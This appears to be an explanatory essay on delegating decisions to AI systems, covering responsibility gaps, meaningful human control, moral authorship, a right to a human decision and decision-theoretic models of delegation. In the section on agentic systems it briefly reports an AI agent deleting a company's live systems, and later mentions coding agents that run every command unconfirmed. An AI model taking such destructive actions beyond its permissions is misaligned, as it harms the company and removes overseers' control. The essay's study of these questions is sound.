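# Delegating decisions to AI while people remain their authors and answer for them

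## Delegating a decision and answering for it

Delegating a decision means giving another party the authority to make it. Managers delegate to subordinates, legislatures to agencies and patients to doctors, and long-standing law and custom help to determine who answers for a bad result. Organisations now also delegate to AI systems. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) lists bail, child protection, tenancy and credit among the decisions for which researchers have studied this practice. Nobody can dismiss, sue or shame an AI system as they could a subordinate, so the people around it must bear all the responsibility. Moral philosophers, lawyers, economists and scholars of public administration argue about which people should answer for the decision, and on what conditions.

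*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) describes an ordinary case in which a firm trains a system on its past hiring records to predict which applicants will become what the firm labels a "high performer". The system returns a ranked shortlist from each pool of applicants, and a recruiter reviews the ranking and decides whom to advance. She may override it whenever she likes, and the firm can say afterwards who signed off on each applicant. The firm is the principal, the party that delegates the decision and on whose behalf it is made. Each applicant is a decision-subject, a person the decision is about.

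### Advice, execution and delegation

What the recruiter has handed over depends on how she uses the ranking. If she reads the applications, forms a view, and then consults the ranking as she might consult a colleague, the system has given advice and she still decides whom to interview. If the firm has already decided to turn down everyone who lacks a nursing licence, and software finds those applicants and sends the letters, the software is executing a decision that people made. In a delegated decision, the ranking itself determines who goes forward. The firm may arrange this openly, by having the software reject everyone below tenth place. It can also happen without anyone planning it, when a recruiter with two hundred applications and one hour approves the top ten names and never opens the rest. The ranking then determined the outcome for the other hundred and ninety applicants, even if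 she formally approved it.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management decisions, borrows a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), on public decisions, calls deference "delegation by another name". That seems too strong for every case, since a recruiter who defers after comparing two years of rankings with how the new staff turned out is not doing the same thing as one who defers because the workday is ending. But the sign-off is poor evidence of who decided. Better evidence would be how often the recruiter departs from the ranking,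 and whether she sees enough of the applicants below the cutoff to have a reason to.

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, treat all automation of decision-making as delegation. In the ideal case, a person hands over thinking tasks, such as inferring from a CV how someone will perform, practical tasks, such as sending the rejection, or both. She sets the overarching goals and has a reasonable guarantee that the system merely implements her will. She also knows that relying on its inferences will affect her own beliefs, and perhaps her values. She then keeps full responsibility for what the system does. As an example of how practice falls short, they describe a human resources employee who has not been properly trained in the limits of applicant-rating software, so she uses it for cases it does not suit. Her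 managers promote it as the normal method, and she has no time for any other. Loi and Spielkamp also do not use full automation as the test for which systems deserve attention, because software that only calculates risk scores for criminal justice may deserve more than fully automatic translation of company news.

### Three senses of responsibility

Philosophers distinguish several questions in asking whether the recruiter is responsible for the shortlist. Gary Watson separated two of them in 1996, in a dispute with Susan Wolf that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts. Wolf thought that tracing bad conduct to a person's values was a superficial kind of assessment if, say, a traumatic childhood had formed those values. Watson replied that the tracing matters in itself, because conduct that comes from someone's values shows where that person stands. Attributability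 means that we can trace an act to someone as theirs. Holding people accountable also involves making demands on them and responding adversely when they fail, which raises considerations of fairness that tracing alone does not. We may attribute cruelty to a man and still think his upbringing is a reason to blame him less.

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that a complete theory of responsibility needs a third conception, answerability, which concerns a person's judgments about reasons. Someone is answerable for an act when others can fairly ask for the reasons behind it. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same title, holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In her view, attributability is not a form of responsibility, and accountability is answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others. Her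 way of identifying what people are answerable for is useful whoever is right. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can at most request an explanation, not a justification, because height does not reflect anybody's judgment.

Accountability also has a more institutional meaning, which is the one organisations can check for. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. If a firm publishes the code of its hiring system, that is transparency, which Bovens counts only as a prerequisite for accountability because no particular forum has to scrutinise the code. If the firm consults applicants about the system's design, that is participation, which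 happens before the fact, whereas accountability looks back. The consequences need not be penalties. Ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to sanction anyone but still obtain redress. The forum need not be the actor's principal either, so a recruiter may have to account for her decisions to a court that never employed her.

These senses of responsibility apply to her to different degrees. The shortlist is attributable to her in the thin sense that the firm can trace it to her signature. It is doubtful that it is attributable to her in Watson's fuller sense, since her approval mostly shows trust in a product. She is accountable, because her employer can question and discipline her. Whether she is answerable depends on the question. It is fair to ask why she approved the list, and she may truthfully reply that, with her time and training, the ranking looked like the fairest and most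 accurate method open to her. Loi and Spielkamp point out that this reply should not satisfy a reasonable questioner if the software was wrong for the post and she did not know it. It is hardly fair to ask her why "high performer" should be the measure of merit, or why old staff records should be the evidence for it, because she inherited the whole evaluative frame, meaning the goals, categories and standards that fix what counts as a good decision before anyone looks at a case. For Walton, holding a person responsible is scapegoating unless she has judgment over that frame.

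Her manager may be in the opposite position, answerable for the decision but not accountable to the person it affects. He chose the software, set the time limits and skimped on the training, so others could fairly ask him for his reasons. But Loi and Spielkamp describe a public office in which a rejected employee can claim an explanation from the human resources department but not from the boss.

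### The responsibility gap

The recruiter's firm has an answerable person, even if the forum questions someone else. A more radical argument holds that some harms may have no answerable person. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this argument its name and standard form.

Matthias's argument starts from an ordinary idea of fairness. We may hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives in light of them. Machines have long fitted this rule because the operating manual specifies what a device will do, which passes control from the maker to the user. Matthias gives the example of a man who burns down his house while using a candle properly. The man is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible, because candles are not commonly expected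 to explode.

A learning machine disrupts this arrangement because its rules can change during use, so no manual can state in advance what it will do. Inspecting a neural network does not help much either, since it stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections rather than in a list of rules that anyone could read. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so an error no longer shows that a programmer was careless. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building gave the lift a wrong command. If neither the manufacturer nor the users had enough control, neither can fairly be blamed. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought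 to be responsible although no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

Matthias grants that societies already live with some harms of this kind. When a remotely driven Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, we call it an accident and share the cost. He is troubled by the growth in such harms. He thinks it unrealistic to expect people to give up machines that learn, and he expects the gap to widen as people come to depend on these machines.

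The remaining candidate for blame is the machine, which Sparrow (2007) considers along with the humans in *Killer Robots*. His case is an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyers of the danger, and a system that learns from its surroundings can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an artillery officer does, but shells do not select targets. The more a weapon selects its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choices. Holding the machine responsible would require being able to punish it, and Sparrow argues that something can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that has a moral claim on us. He compares such weapons to child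 soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little to bear the blame themselves.

Sparrow's conclusion that using these weapons would be unethical needs a further premise about war, that the least we owe our enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for their deaths. A person who rejects this premise can accept that there is a responsibility gap and still deploy the weapon. Sparrow thinks the problem remains even when a human controls the trigger. A fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe makes the final decision on whether to fire, but depends crucially on a classification made by someone or something else. The recruiter depends in the same way on the ranking she is given.

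The argument fits the recruiter less well than the pilot in one respect. Walton's hiring system learns from old records before the firm deploys it, so if the firm then leaves it unchanged, someone could have tested it on last year's applicants first, which weakens the claim that nobody had control. The claim about knowledge holds up better, because she sees how the system ranks applicants but not why. Loi and Spielkamp doubt that learning or opacity is the root cause of the problem, since many systems without computers also spread responsibility among many people. If they are right, the gap in the recruiter's firm results largely from how the firm organized its work. Accordingly, one group of replies to Matthias and Sparrow assigns the responsibility to roles and institutions.

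*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) gives three new premises for applying the argument to AI agents that carry out operations without a prompt at each step: no single actor controls every link in the causal chain, the agents act faster than people can intercept them, and the law assumes a sequence of human decisions. Medsker and Virmani also distrust the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without moment-to-moment direction, and Kantians use it for a being that gives itself the moral law. When an agent deletes a company's live systems and the company blames "autonomous behaviour", it obscures the role of the person who set the agent's permissions. The warning also applies to Sparrow's argument, which gains force only as a weapon's autonomy becomes more than freedom from supervision.

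### Four principles

Four demands recur in writing on these problems in moral philosophy, law, management research and public administration, though the writers do not present them as a set.

The first step is deliberate delegation. An organisation should hand a decision to an AI system only when someone with the authority to do so has chosen to, knowing what is being handed over, within what limits, and how to take it back. Otherwise, real authority can gradually move to the software through habit and time pressure, without anyone having decided that it should.

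Another demand is that whoever must account for a decision should understand why it came out as it did well enough to defend it, and that the decision-subject should understand it well enough to contest it. Without this understanding, an account may only repeat the output. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe the opacity of machine-learning systems as a serious problem, especially in criminal justice, health care and finance. Understanding also varies with the person, as Loi and Spielkamp stress, so an explanation that satisfies an engineer may not help the recruiter.

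The principle of moral authorship holds that when people and machines shape a decision together, some person should have exercised their own judgment over its ends and standards, so that it expresses reasons that person is prepared to defend. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that a human may retain nominal authority but lack any "moral connection to the result", and that organisations may then place people in the chain merely to absorb liability, an arrangement Madeleine Elish named the moral crumple zone. Walton, who makes authorship his central norm, identifies five points at which people most easily skip the judgment it requires.

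Justice before efficiency is the principle that an organisation should not gain speed or savings by treating the people subject to its decisions unjustly. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* summarises research in which delegation to AI replicated bias, invaded privacy, entrenched inequality and injured people's dignity. Interviewed for *AI decision-making* on IBM's website (Bonderud, 2025), the consultant Guy Pearce blames the tendency of such tools to seek the most efficient path over the most ethical one. Efficiency and ethics do not always conflict. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* also cites evidence that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions. Where the quicker method is also the fairer one, this principle gives no reason to refuse it.

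### Who should decide

The concern is older than any of these texts, but the origin of its most famous early statement is poorly documented. A photographed page, supposedly from an internal IBM training in 1979, reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and adds that computers should therefore not make management decisions. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, tried to trace its origin. He believes the image first appeared online in February 2017, in a post by someone who had found the page among their father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archive searched its collection several times without finding the document, but this proves little because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud quotes the line on IBM's own site but cites only "IBM Training Manual, 1979", which adds no independent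 confirmation. The page may well be genuine, but the only evidence is one image and the poster's account.

The argument that a computer must not make decisions because it cannot answer for them leaves out a step. It holds only if whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. There are three competing views on this point.

On the first view, a human must author the decision, at least when the stakes are high enough. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) holds that when someone's life or liberty is in question, leaving the decision to a non-human can be unjust even if human experts agree that the decision is right. A rival view is that the better decision-maker should decide. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models delegation as a choice under uncertainty in which a principal weighs how well the system's aims match hers, how accurate it is, and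 how much more it can do than she can. The third view assigns responsibility to roles and institutions. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) denies that digital systems are adequate candidates for moral agency, which leaves the people and organizations that use them to answer for the decisions.

The defenders of these views disagree about whether a correct decision can still wrong the person it concerns because no human made it. They also disagree about what counts as a human decision. If people write the rules and a system applies them, people may have decided every case in advance, but *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* rejects this for cases the rules did not anticipate. They also disagree about whether the person who answers for a judgment must have made it, or whether an office can answer for a judgment that nobody in it made.

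## The view that a human must author the decision

Some people who think a human must author important decisions would keep certain ones away from machines altogether. They would not let software set a prison sentence, for example, however closely judges supervised it. Others would let a machine handle almost any decision, including a sentence, as long as a person has exercised judgment over what the decision is for and what counts as a good one. Both groups have to explain why human involvement matters even when the machine would decide correctly, because otherwise they are only predicting that machines will make mistakes.

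### Decisions reserved for humans

The philosopher Christine Susienka defends the stricter position in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system consistently reaches the same conclusions as human experts, so her objection does not depend on error or bias. She limits her objection to high-stakes decisions by someone who already has duties to the person concerned, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient.

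Her argument starts from recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are entitled to simply as moral agents. Unlike admiration, people do not have to earn it, so a judge must take even a burglar seriously as a moral equal.

The next premise concerns decisions that deeply affect someone's life, such as a court's decision to imprison a person for life or an insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment that would save her. Before such a decision takes effect, this respect requires someone to endorse it for that particular person, knowing what it will mean for her, and to tell her. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. She thinks that even a judge who sentences correctly should feel the gravity of the choice, and that we would have reason to worry about one who did not.

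She then argues that an AI system cannot fill this role. She grants that such systems are rudimentary agents, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But they have no self-consciousness or emotions, and they do not share human vulnerability. A judge could lose her own liberty, and a doctor will probably be a patient one day. Susienka holds that this shared vulnerability can lead to compassion and helps a person convey respect sincerely.

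A human who merely passes on the system's answer does not solve the problem, because reporting a conclusion is different from endorsing it. If nobody has endorsed a criminal sentence, nobody has borne the burden of imposing it, and the defendant has not received the respect he is due, even if the sentence is correct. Matthias's responsibility gap is a different problem, since it concerns harms for which people cannot find anyone to blame.

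Susienka denies that a court in which the same unbiased system sentenced everyone would treat defendants as equals, because it would treat them all the same without recognising any of them. She adds that such a system judges people by their postcodes or their parents' conduct, whereas each person deserves a judgment about her own case. This second point is weaker than the rest of her argument. She writes that probability gives no information about an individual case, but a doctor who ignored the survival rates of patients with similar tumours would be treating his patient badly. The patient can reasonably demand that someone ask whether the statistics fit her. The argument from recognition does not need the claim about statistics, since it would apply equally to a machine that studied a single defendant for a year.

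Susienka also thinks that delegation harms the people who delegate. She follows John Dewey in holding that people thrive partly by taking responsibility for their society, and that democracies start to break down when people feel that their contribution makes no difference. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself must keep considering whether the law is just. Susienka mentions people who defied the US Fugitive Slave Act and juries that refuse to apply a law. A system that predicts the legally correct outcome would not recommend either action. This argument depends on what happens to judges and citizens over many years, so evidence could count against it. The argument also gives the individual defendant no grounds to complain on his own behalf.

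She concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, whether or not the law currently grants it. She would leave the limits of this right to public deliberation, but she expects it to cover decisions about liberty, health and relationships. She would allow a machine to decide where that is the best option, as it may be when the alternative is a long delay, provided that people admit the moral loss and try to limit it.

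One compromise is to let the machine propose a sentence and have a judge approve or override it. Susienka doubts that judges would override it often, given the psychological and institutional pressure to conform. But that is a prediction about how judges would behave. If a judge did think the proposal through and make it her own, Susienka's main objection would seem not to apply, because someone would have borne the weight of the decision.

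### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons, neither of which depends on a prior relationship between the parties. They first argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, which takes something like moral imagination or the ability to see certain facts as moral considerations, and that machines cannot have these abilities. They also argue that even a machine that made moral decisions as well as soldiers do could not act for the right reasons, and they think that decisions about life and death call for an agent who can.

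To show that reasons matter separately from results, Purves and his co-authors imagine a racist who enlists in a just war because it lets him kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets, yet something still seems wrong with what he does. A defendant might feel the same about a judge who gave him the correct sentence out of spite. A machine feels no hatred, so a closer comparison is their example of a sociopathic soldier, who is completely unmoved by the moral reasons for and against killing. An army may recruit a few such people by accident, but they think it would be much worse for a country to adopt a policy of sending large numbers of them to war. They regard deploying autonomous weapons as a policy of that kind.

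They do not think this objection settles the matter by itself. It could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They accept, for instance, that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be better in that respect than an ordinary one, even though it would choose whom to kill, which an ordinary mine does not, and would do so without the right reasons.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* argues that the comparison with soldiers can favor the machine. Real soldiers are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, whereas a machine cannot act for the wrong ones. If only reasons matter, an army should therefore prefer the machine, unless its soldiers are ideal. This is a good reply to the example of the racist, which depends on a bad motive. It is less effective against the example of the sociopath, who may, like the machine, have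 no bad motive.

Purves and Jenkins, writing later with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge another difficulty, which is that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a human does the killing. They ask whether the objections to autonomous weapons apply equally to long-distance weapons that humans guide. A guided missile has no reasons for what it does, but the officer who launches it may have good ones. If an autonomous system can carry out a person's reasons in a similar way, its own lack of reasons matters less than how well it is connected to that person.

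### Meaningful human control

People debating autonomous weapons usually call this connection meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out what it would require. A human presence is not enough, because an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on controls very little.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if it results from a way of deciding that can respond to reasons and that they have made their own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin toss her way of deciding, so she cannot blame the coin for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the way its users decide, and derive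 two conditions it must meet to be under meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts were different. One example is a classifier that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It was tracking the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A hiring system that favoured people with unbroken employment could fail in the same way. Its past choices might have turned out well, but it would mark down an excellent applicant who had spent two years caring for a parent.

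The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap.

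Neither condition requires a person to be near the act. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators. A city can improve control over self-driving cars by giving them separate lanes, so that they never meet the cyclists they cannot handle. This partly answers Matthias and Sparrow, because better design, training and institutions can sometimes prevent a responsibility gap. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the robots of their time would fail the test if they could start attacks unsupervised on an ordinary battlefield.

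Control does not guarantee a good decision either. They describe a commander who, for military advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Both conditions hold, since the weapon tracks her reasons and the attack traces to her, but her reasons are bad.

### Control without authorship

Walton, an independent researcher whose company builds AI systems for small businesses, argues in a June 2026 preprint that people can have this kind of control over a decision that nobody has authored. The recruiter in his example can override the ranking, which tracks the firm's stated reasons and traces to people who understand how it works. But nobody at the firm decided that "high performer", as the software measures it, was the right standard for this post. Tracking and tracing connect people to the system's operation, and both can hold even if nobody judged whether the system's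 standards were appropriate.

A defender of meaningful human control could object that a system must track the relevant moral reasons, so one that uses a biased measure of merit already fails. Walton accepts this reading and replies with a case in which the frame is sound. A system sorts customer support requests by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition of escalation that nobody disputes. The system meets both the tracking and tracing conditions, yet the operator may never have decided what standard a prediction must meet before she acts on it. Conversely, the case of the unlawful commander shows that a decision can have an author and still be wrong.

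These cases show that authorship differs from both control and correctness, but not that it always matters. If the support requests arrive in a sensible order, it is hard to say who has a complaint. Authorship matters more in hiring, where people reasonably disagree about what makes a good employee and an applicant may be turned down because of the answer.

### Five points of judgment

Walton thinks that a serious failure of judgment at any one of his five points can leave the whole decision without an author.

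Someone must decide what the system should aim for. A hiring system might predict how long people stay, how much they produce, or some quality that is harder to measure but that the firm should value more. Choosing among these is a value judgment, but it can look technical when it is framed as choosing a variable to predict.

Someone must also set the standards that separate a good output from a bad one, such as accuracy, fairness or legality. Walton insists that these standards must come from outside the model. If the firm trusts a ranking because the software reports high confidence in it, the firm is in effect using the software's own output to check that output.

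Verification means deciding what to check, what to check it against, and which consequences must wait for the check, and then making sure the check happens. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, shows why a good success rate cannot replace it. She imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal they cannot see, using only the score from a similar snow-tracking classifier. The classifier's high reported success rate holds only for pictures like those it learned from. For Babushkina, acting responsibly here means evaluating the reasons for believing the output before bringing the animal home.

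Walton thinks a good track record makes people less likely to check. He cites Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger shuttle disaster. A component repeatedly performed outside its tested limits and came back intact, and people took each safe return as evidence that the limit was safe to cross. A recruiter who has seen two years of good rankings has similar grounds to stop checking them, and those grounds may be reasonable until an unusual applicant appears.

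A proposal becomes an act when it is accepted, for example when rejection letters go out based on a ranking. Walton wants an identifiable person to decide whether to accept a proposal. He points to what developers call "YOLO mode", a setting that makes some coding agents carry out every proposed command without asking for confirmation.

Lastly, someone must take responsibility for the result in its final form, including effects that nobody intended but someone could have foreseen.

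Walton's example of success is a physician who uses software to draft her clinical notes. She wants an accurate record for the patient's care, and her profession has set the standards for one. She corrects the draft against what happened in the room, nothing enters the record until she signs, and the note carries her name. She is the note's author even if the software wrote most of the words, so people can automate much of the work and remain authors of the result.

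People also need not repeat every judgment for each decision. Someone can settle the ends and standards once, perhaps far from where others use them, but people have to verify and accept each decision and settle its final form. Someone must actually have made each of these judgments, and being willing to defend one is not enough. For example, a recruiter who would defend "high performer" if asked may never have chosen it.

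Walton says that present systems need a human or institutional author, but he leaves open whether a sufficiently capable future system could author a decision. Anyone who wants to rule that out needs a further argument about what machines lack.

### What a machine cannot be exposed to

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) make an argument of this kind that does not rely on machines being opaque or hard to control. They call knowledge and control a red herring, because humans often lack them too. People asked to explain their behaviour may invent reasons without realising it. Some researchers have reported experiments in which cues people barely noticed shifted votes and donations, though others dispute how well such findings replicate. If gaps in knowledge and control were enough to remove responsibility, humans would be responsible for little of what they do.

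Vallor and Vierkant build instead on P. F. Strawson, who explained responsibility through feelings such as resentment, indignation and gratitude. Later philosophers, including Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, argue that holding people responsible is justified because it can make them more responsible. For example, a patient tells her doctor that his careless remark hurt her, and he feels the reproach and takes more care next time. The exchange depends on each being vulnerable to the other. Software lacks the moral and emotional experience that would make it vulnerable to reproach, so a person it harms cannot affect it in this way. Vallor and Vierkant call this asymmetry a vulnerability gap.

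When a company retrains its software after complaints, the new version may do less harm, but the improvement depends on somebody at the company taking the complaints seriously. Vallor and Vierkant worry even more about the people around these systems than about the software. In large organisations, many of these people work so far from those harmed that they never have to face them. If a self-driving car ploughed through a homeless encampment to avoid a traffic jam, Vallor and Vierkant think a corporate fine without any targeted blame would not satisfy the victims.

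This is a good reason to want an answerable person whom victims can reach, but it does not show that this person must have made the decision. A hospital director who meets the families of patients harmed by software she approved is exposed to their anger, although she decided none of the cases. The conclusion that she should have authored those decisions also requires either Susienka's claim that patients deserve recognition in the decision itself, or Walton's claim that it is scapegoating to blame people for a frame over which nobody exercised judgment.

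### Hurried judges and inherited rules

Human decisions often fail these tests too. A judge with forty cases on her list may spend a few minutes on each and take the sentence from a guideline. A doctor may follow a protocol she has never questioned. If the judge does not bear the moral weight of the decision, a defendant loses no recognition when software replaces her, and he may receive a more accurate sentence.

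Walton replies that following an inherited rule is compatible with authorship. The physician adopted her profession's standards by entering a profession that sets and revises them, so she can work quickly and still author her notes. A firm that buys software with a built-in definition of merit has made no such commitment. He accepts that many institutions failed his test long before AI, but argues that AI makes the failure easier to commit and harder to notice. He gives a similar answer to the objection that human judgment is biased. The hiring system learned its bias from human records, so removing the person who might have questioned those records leaves the bias in place with nobody to answer for it.

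Susienka thinks that turning to machines because people treat one another unfairly means giving up on people's ability to improve. She also worries that institutions that rely on AI will have less reason to hire and train people for these roles.

These replies are a better defense of the busy physician than of the judge who has stopped thinking. A defendant whose case comes up this week gains little from the prospect of better courts in ten years. The remaining argument for giving him a human judge is that she may still respond if his lawyer gets her to stop and consider him. The value of that chance depends on how often judges do respond and how many more mistakes they make than the software would.

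### When people prefer the machine

Some people care more about whether a decision is correct than whether a human made it. Susienka concedes that someone who has suffered biased treatment in a country with a history of applying its laws unequally might reasonably prefer an AI judge, and she does not insist on preventing that choice. She also cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She takes the result as a reason to ask how people came to distrust one another so much, not simply to use more AI.

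Because she concedes that a defendant may waive his right to a human judge, the right she defends protects his choice and does not justify forbidding AI judges to people who want them. A ban would need support from her other argument, about what delegation does to judges and citizens, and she does not take it that far.

The preference for accuracy also makes more sense for some decisions than for others. A patient who asks whether a lump is malignant wants to know a fact, and her doctor shows her no disrespect by using the most accurate instrument available. But if she needs an expensive drug that gives her a one in ten chance of survival, whether an insurer should pay for it depends partly on what other people owe her. A machine can estimate the chance more accurately, but that does not settle the question, so the demand for a person who will take responsibility for the answer is more convincing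 here. Bail involves both kinds of question, because a court has to predict whether the defendant will return for trial and decide how much risk the public should accept to keep an unconvicted person out of jail.

Susienka and Purves and colleagues accept that a machine's advantages can sometimes outweigh their objections, but they do not say how many mistakes the machine would have to prevent.

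## The view that the better decision-maker should decide

People who think the better decision-maker should decide count any overall reduction in harm as a reason to prefer the machine. They hold that courts, hospitals and benefit offices make decisions for the sake of the people affected. If a machine would make fewer or less serious mistakes, then keeping a human decider causes avoidable harm, which someone must justify to the people harmed. Susienka would say that those people received recognition in return, but that may be little comfort to a man jailed by mistake for four months.

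*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) recounts how the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018, under pressure from the community. The city went back to relying on human judgment and found defective pipes far less often. Some households presumably waited longer for safe pipes. The case is unusually clear because everybody agreed on what counted as success.

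This view needs a way of comparing human and machine decisions, because showing that humans decide badly doesn't show that machines would do better. A judge who is wrong a third of the time is still the better choice if the software is wrong half the time. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise arguments that go straight from the flaws of human judgment to the conclusion that machines would improve on it. They think such arguments overlook special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people.

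### When a principal should delegate

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* offers a formal comparison that starts from the fact that people often delegate to others whose aims differ from theirs. An investor who would rather not pay fees may still hire a financial adviser, because his better choices more than make up for them. The same reasoning applies to an accurate AI system whose aims differ slightly from those of the person delegating to it.

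An invented example shows how accuracy trades off against shared aims. Suppose a human gets a certain kind of decision right 80% of the time, and each success is worth 100 to the principal. The human's decisions are then worth 80 on average. An AI system gets 95% right, but because its aims differ slightly from the principal's, each success is worth only 90 to her. Its decisions are worth 85.5 on average, so she should delegate. If the AI's successes were worth less than about 84 each, she should keep the human.

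This arithmetic is right only if failures do no harm. Suppose instead that the human's mistakes are harmless but each of the system's rare mistakes does 200 units of harm, perhaps because they are blunders no person would make. The system's value then falls from 85.5 to 75.5, and the principal should keep the human after all. She therefore needs to know how much harm the mistakes do, as well as how often they happen.

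The third factor in the model is reach, meaning the decisions an agent is able to take. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, and each must decide which boxes to open. A box may contain a gain or a loss, and they know the possible amounts but not the actual one. Alice can open three boxes, while Bob can open the same three and two more that always contain a gain. The paper scores each of them as the average loss from mistakes minus the average gain from boxes rightly opened, so a lower score is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, so she should delegate to him even though his judgment is no better than hers. Reach can also be a reason not to delegate, because a system that can manipulate people or conduct high-stakes negotiations automatically may put its principal in situations that she would never have faced by herself.

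All this concerns whether to hand over a particular kind of decision. Being willing to hand over any decision whatever is much more demanding. Suppose first that the agent shares the principal's values. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that she should then prefer its choice in every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts it. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, she expects the same:

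E_π[*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

Here E_π is the principal's expectation and E is the agent's. If their values may differ, the requirement is stricter. Once she has learned what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer one course of action to another whenever she does. This is because if she prefers A to B and the agent prefers B to A, she should not have handed over a choice between exactly those two.

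A narrower delegation can still make sense despite such disagreements. Suppose someone will offer the principal a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her forecaster will put it at either 60% or 40%, but she believes he is far too cautious and that it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. If she lets him decide whether to buy, she expects to do better than she would without his forecast at prices between 40 and 60 cents, and no worse at any other price. If the ticket costs 90 cents and he says 60%, he will refuse to buy it, though she would want to after hearing his forecast. She should still delegate the decision, since without his forecast she would not have bought at that price either.

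A principal should keep the kinds of decisions she can recognise the agent makes worse than she does, even if she might expect to gain on average by handing over the full mixture. For example, a hospital could let software read scans but not decide which patients get the next free bed.

The model assumes that both parties have consistent beliefs and preferences, which the paper admits is often untrue of AI systems built on neural networks. The paper argues that the result is still informative, because if handing over everything is hard to justify with a transparent and rational agent, it should be harder with an opaque one. A principal unsure how well a system will perform can sometimes find out by trying it repeatedly and comparing results. Trial and error is reasonable for sorting support requests, but the paper warns that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise. The principal also needs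 to see how the decisions turned out, which is not always possible.

### Judges and algorithms in bail decisions

Bail became the standard test case for this comparison because the decision depends heavily on predicting what the defendant will do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the court could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

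The obvious objection is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. When a judge jailed a man whom the algorithm would have released, the simulation has to assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But the judge may have noticed something the records leave out, such as the man's behavior in the courtroom, that suggested he was a worse risk than those defendants.

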